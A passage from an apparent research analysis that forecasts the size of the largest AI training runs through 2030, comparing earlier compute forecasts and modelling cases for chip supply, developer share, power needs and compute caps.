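| Epoch AI, 2024 | 10% to 40% | 80% | 2 to 9 months | One campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts, or linked sites with 2 to 45 | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP feasible by 2030 |
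| EPRI, with Epoch AI, 2025 | Not used | Not used | About 200 days in 2030 | No limit modeled | 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | One run used 2.5% of world capacity in 2025 | Included in the 2.5% | Little growth expected | Probably several | 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP and about 10 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Dean, for *AI 2027*, 2025 | 14% to 18% from April 2026 | 36%, falling to 20% | 4 to 12 months | No limit modeled | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by March 2027 |

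Epoch AI first reached its 2024 figure of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by extending the fourfold yearly growth in training compute to 2030, which gave a run 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It then estimated the power such a run would need, starting from the 27 megawatts used to train Llama. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit training by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

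Epoch AI used a share of total capacity only to check whether one company could get enough power for the largest run. It expected US AI data centers to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030 and assumed that 26% of this would go to one run. That gave about 8 gigawatts, which was enough for the run.

The OpenAI run calculated above would have used 349,000 of the world's 16 million operational H100e, or 2.2%. The assumed 26% is twelve times as high. The company's assumed share of world capacity is three times as high (33% instead of 11%), and the assumed fraction of that share used for the run is four times as high (80% instead of 20%). With 2.2% of 30 gigawatts, a developer would have less than 0.7 gigawatts for the run, which would be about a tenth of the size Epoch AI thought feasible.

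The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2024 forecast was about what a determined company could do by 2030, and OpenAI's usual practice in 2025 doesn't settle that. Still, a 40% share for one lab is hard to believe now, given how many large buyers are competing for chips. The forecast's power figure, on the other hand, was too low. At the end of 2026 the world's AI chips will need about 40 gigawatts of IT power, if the 26 million H100e added this year provide about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. The United States probably has at least half of that, so it may be near the forecast's 30 gigawatts four years early. These two errors partly cancel, which is one reason 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> still looks possible.

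EPRI gets its range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest run by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in hardware efficiency and run length. Each year, training compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware efficiency improves by 33% to 52%, and runs get 10% to 20% longer. At the middle of these ranges, the power for the largest run grows by 4.2 ÷ 1.42 ÷ 1.15, or about 2.6-fold a year. EPRI expects AI data centers worldwide to need 60 to 140 gigawatts in 2030, depending on the method. If the total is 120 gigawatts, the largest run would take 3% to 13% of it. Epoch AI, which did the analysis with EPRI, cautions that this much power may not be available, especially at the upper end.

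A footnote in *AI in 2030* has the clearest warning about the share of computing capacity that training runs use. Frontier runs were using about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity, so they could grow 4- to 5-fold a year while capacity grew 2.3-fold. If runs stop getting longer, as Epoch AI expects, they can't keep growing that fast for long. After five years, a single run would need 40% of world capacity at fourfold annual growth, and more than all of it at fivefold.

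The report's headline number, a run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, is easier to reach. It is 200 times the size of Grok 4, which means growth of only about 2.9-fold a year for five years, and the share would rise to about 8%. The report also says that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of today's largest. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, so the two statements agree only if "today's largest" means a run closer to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

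Dean's forecast is the most useful to check, because it lists every input for each run and two of the runs were due to finish by now. Dean forecast 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, close to the 16 million and 42 million estimated here. The leading company's forecast share of the total in late 2025 was 9%, and OpenAI had about 11%. But the run forecast to finish in February 2026 was 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, eight times the largest documented run.

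Secrecy may explain some of that gap, but most of it probably comes from the assumption that 40% of the company's compute goes into one model for eight months. Dean estimated supply well, but that assumption about allocation still lacks support.

### Three cases to 2030

Suppose the world's AI compute grows tenfold in four years, from 42 million operational H100e at the end of 2026 to 420 million at the end of 2030. That is about 1.8-fold a year, well below the 2.6-fold growth of 2026. Even if each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, yearly spending would have to rise by about 80% over the period. The chips would need roughly 170 gigawatts, somewhat more than EPRI's highest estimate. The 2.3-fold annual growth in *AI in 2030* would lead to 1.2 billion H100e, which would need about 400 gigawatts. US power plants produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so that rate looks hard to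 sustain until 2030.

In all three cases below, the largest developer starts with 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and uses 15% of its fleet for a 130-day run that ends in December. Utilization falls from 30% to 25% by 2030 as reinforcement learning takes up more of the run. In the first case, nothing else changes. In the second, the developer's share of the world's compute rises to 22% by the end of 2028 and then stays there. In the third, that share rises in the same way, but the part of the fleet used for the run shrinks by a quarter each year, to just under 5% in 2030.

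| Case | December 2026 | December 2028 | December 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shares | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.7-fold |
| Developer share rises, then levels off | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 7.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.0-fold |
| Developer share rises, allocation falls | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.5-fold |

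The starting figure fits the historical trend surprisingly well. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run would reach 4.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> in December 2026. A slower estimate comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). Spending on training has grown about 2.6-fold a year and the compute per dollar about 1.35-fold, which multiply to 3.5-fold growth and give 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Dean's run for March 2027 is about four times as large as the starting figure, mainly because it lasts a year and takes 36% of the company's compute. (It would be larger still if Dean had assumed 8-bit training.)

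After 2026, every case falls well short of the old trend. The largest run could grow four- or fivefold a year from 2020 to 2025 because several inputs were rising together. In the second case, world compute is the only input that still grows much after 2028, and it grows 1.8-fold.

The rise in the developer's share makes the 2030 run 1.6 times larger, but the assumed fall in allocation more than cancels this by cutting the run to about a third of the size. The incomplete record of what the largest runs cost suggests that the allocation is falling faster than assumed.

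The second case is the best single guess for 2030, because the central estimates for the inputs (10% of the fleet for 200 days) give a run of almost the same size. The table shows how much the size changes when one input takes the lowest or highest value that seemed plausible earlier.

| Input in 2030 | Range | Largest run (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run's part of research compute while under way | 5% to 45% | 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 9 |
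| World operational compute | 265 million to 1.2 billion H100e | 4.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 4 |
| Developer share | 12% to 35% | 3.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.9 |
| Run length | 100 to 270 days | 3.5 to 9.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.7 |
| Utilization | 15% to 40% | 4.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.7 |
| Research's part of the fleet | 35% to 65% | 4.9 to 9.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.9 |

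Allocation is still the assumption that matters most, but the world total now comes second. The world total didn't matter in 2025, because Epoch AI measured OpenAI's fleet directly from its power use. Nobody can yet measure the fleets of 2030, and small differences in growth compound over several years.

If the errors are independent, the largest run in 2030 will probably be between 10<sup>28</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The 2024 forecast of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> and the *AI in 2030* figure of 10<sup>29</sup> are both within that range but above the central guess. Reaching 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> would require world compute to grow 2.3-fold a year, or a developer to put nearly three times the usual share of its fleet into one run.

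Limits on the size of individual sites could lower these numbers, though probably not by much. In 2028 the run in the second case would need 3.8 million H100e, and three-quarters of Fairwater Wisconsin would provide 3.4 million if the site opens as planned. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that the site would manage over 225 runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027. If each of those runs takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three-quarters of the site could do about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 130 days at 16-bit precision, and perhaps twice that at 8-bit. Even with the delay to May 2028, the site would be ready in time for a run that ends in December.

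By 2030, a 200-day run would need about 8 million H100e. With the chips available then, this would take around 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 3.5 gigawatts with cooling, which is just under the bottom of EPRI's range. Hyperion could host the run if Meta built all 5 gigawatts it has announced. Most other developers would have to link two to four campuses and accept a loss of perhaps 5% to 15%. A developer that couldn't link sites, and whose largest campus had 2 gigawatts, would be limited to a run of about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

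### If total capacity stopped growing

Even if total capacity stayed at 42 million H100e from the end of 2026, with new chips only replacing lost capacity, the largest run could still grow, because it would be using only about 2% of the total.

| Change | From | Moderate | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer share | 14% | 20% | 35% |
| Part of the fleet in the run | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Run length | 130 days | 200 days | 270 days |
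| Utilization | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Growth | | 5-fold | 28-fold |

(About a fifth of the growth factor in each column comes from timing. Once a fleet stops growing, a run has the use of its full size from the first day.)

The determined developer's run would be larger than the central no-freeze guess for 2030. This is close to an upper limit, because the developer would have to buy out rivals, turn away many customers and stop most of its experiments. The moderate column is easier to imagine. There, a run growing fivefold a year would use up the extra room in about twelve months, and could then grow only if shares shifted again.

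Few real limits would directly fix the number of chips. A rule might stop companies from opening new data centers, or a fall in investment might keep spending flat, and each would affect total computing capacity differently. The last column below uses the shares from the second case, with the developer's share at 22%.

| What stays fixed after 2026 | World compute at the end of 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
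|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in the central projection | 420 million H100e | 7.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Yearly spending on new capacity | 300 million | 5.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Gigawatts added each year | 265 million | 4.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Total gigawatts, with a quarter of the chips replaced each year | 100 million | 1.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Total H100e | 42 million | 7.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Level spending makes little difference because the stock of compute would keep growing. Epoch AI also argues that a slowdown in spending would not stop progress suddenly. Even if data centers got no new power, compute could more than double in four years as owners replaced old chips with more efficient ones.

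If a government limited construction to stop the largest runs from growing, the limits would therefore take several years to work. They would also affect everyone who uses AI chips, although the largest run needs only a few percent of the chips. They might even push chips toward the biggest developers, who can pay the most when chips are scarce. Limits on the size of a single campus would have even less effect, because developers could link several smaller ones. However, officials can see a building site from the air, and a company can't easily hide a data center that uses a gigawatt of power.

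A direct limit on run size would take effect at once, whatever the number of chips. Under a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the leading developer's run at the end of 2026 would reach the limit in about 22 days, and the whole fleet could do that much computation in just over three days. The cap would be hard to enforce, because the same fleet could do about a hundred runs of the permitted size in a year, and from outside they would look much like one forbidden run. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing. They would also have to add up all the training that goes into a model, as the EU's rules try to do, because otherwise a developer could evade the cap by continuing to train a finished model in stages.

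Neither kind of rule keeps capabilities constant. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a rate that researchers dispute, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to a run of 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2026. Models would then keep improving under a fixed cap, and a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent that.

Some rules could instead apply to any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run, so that the threshold rises as runs grow. Officials would then need to know the size of the largest run. Given the range estimated above, the threshold in 2030 could fall anywhere from 10<sup>27</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and only the developers would know where unless the law required them to report the size of their runs.
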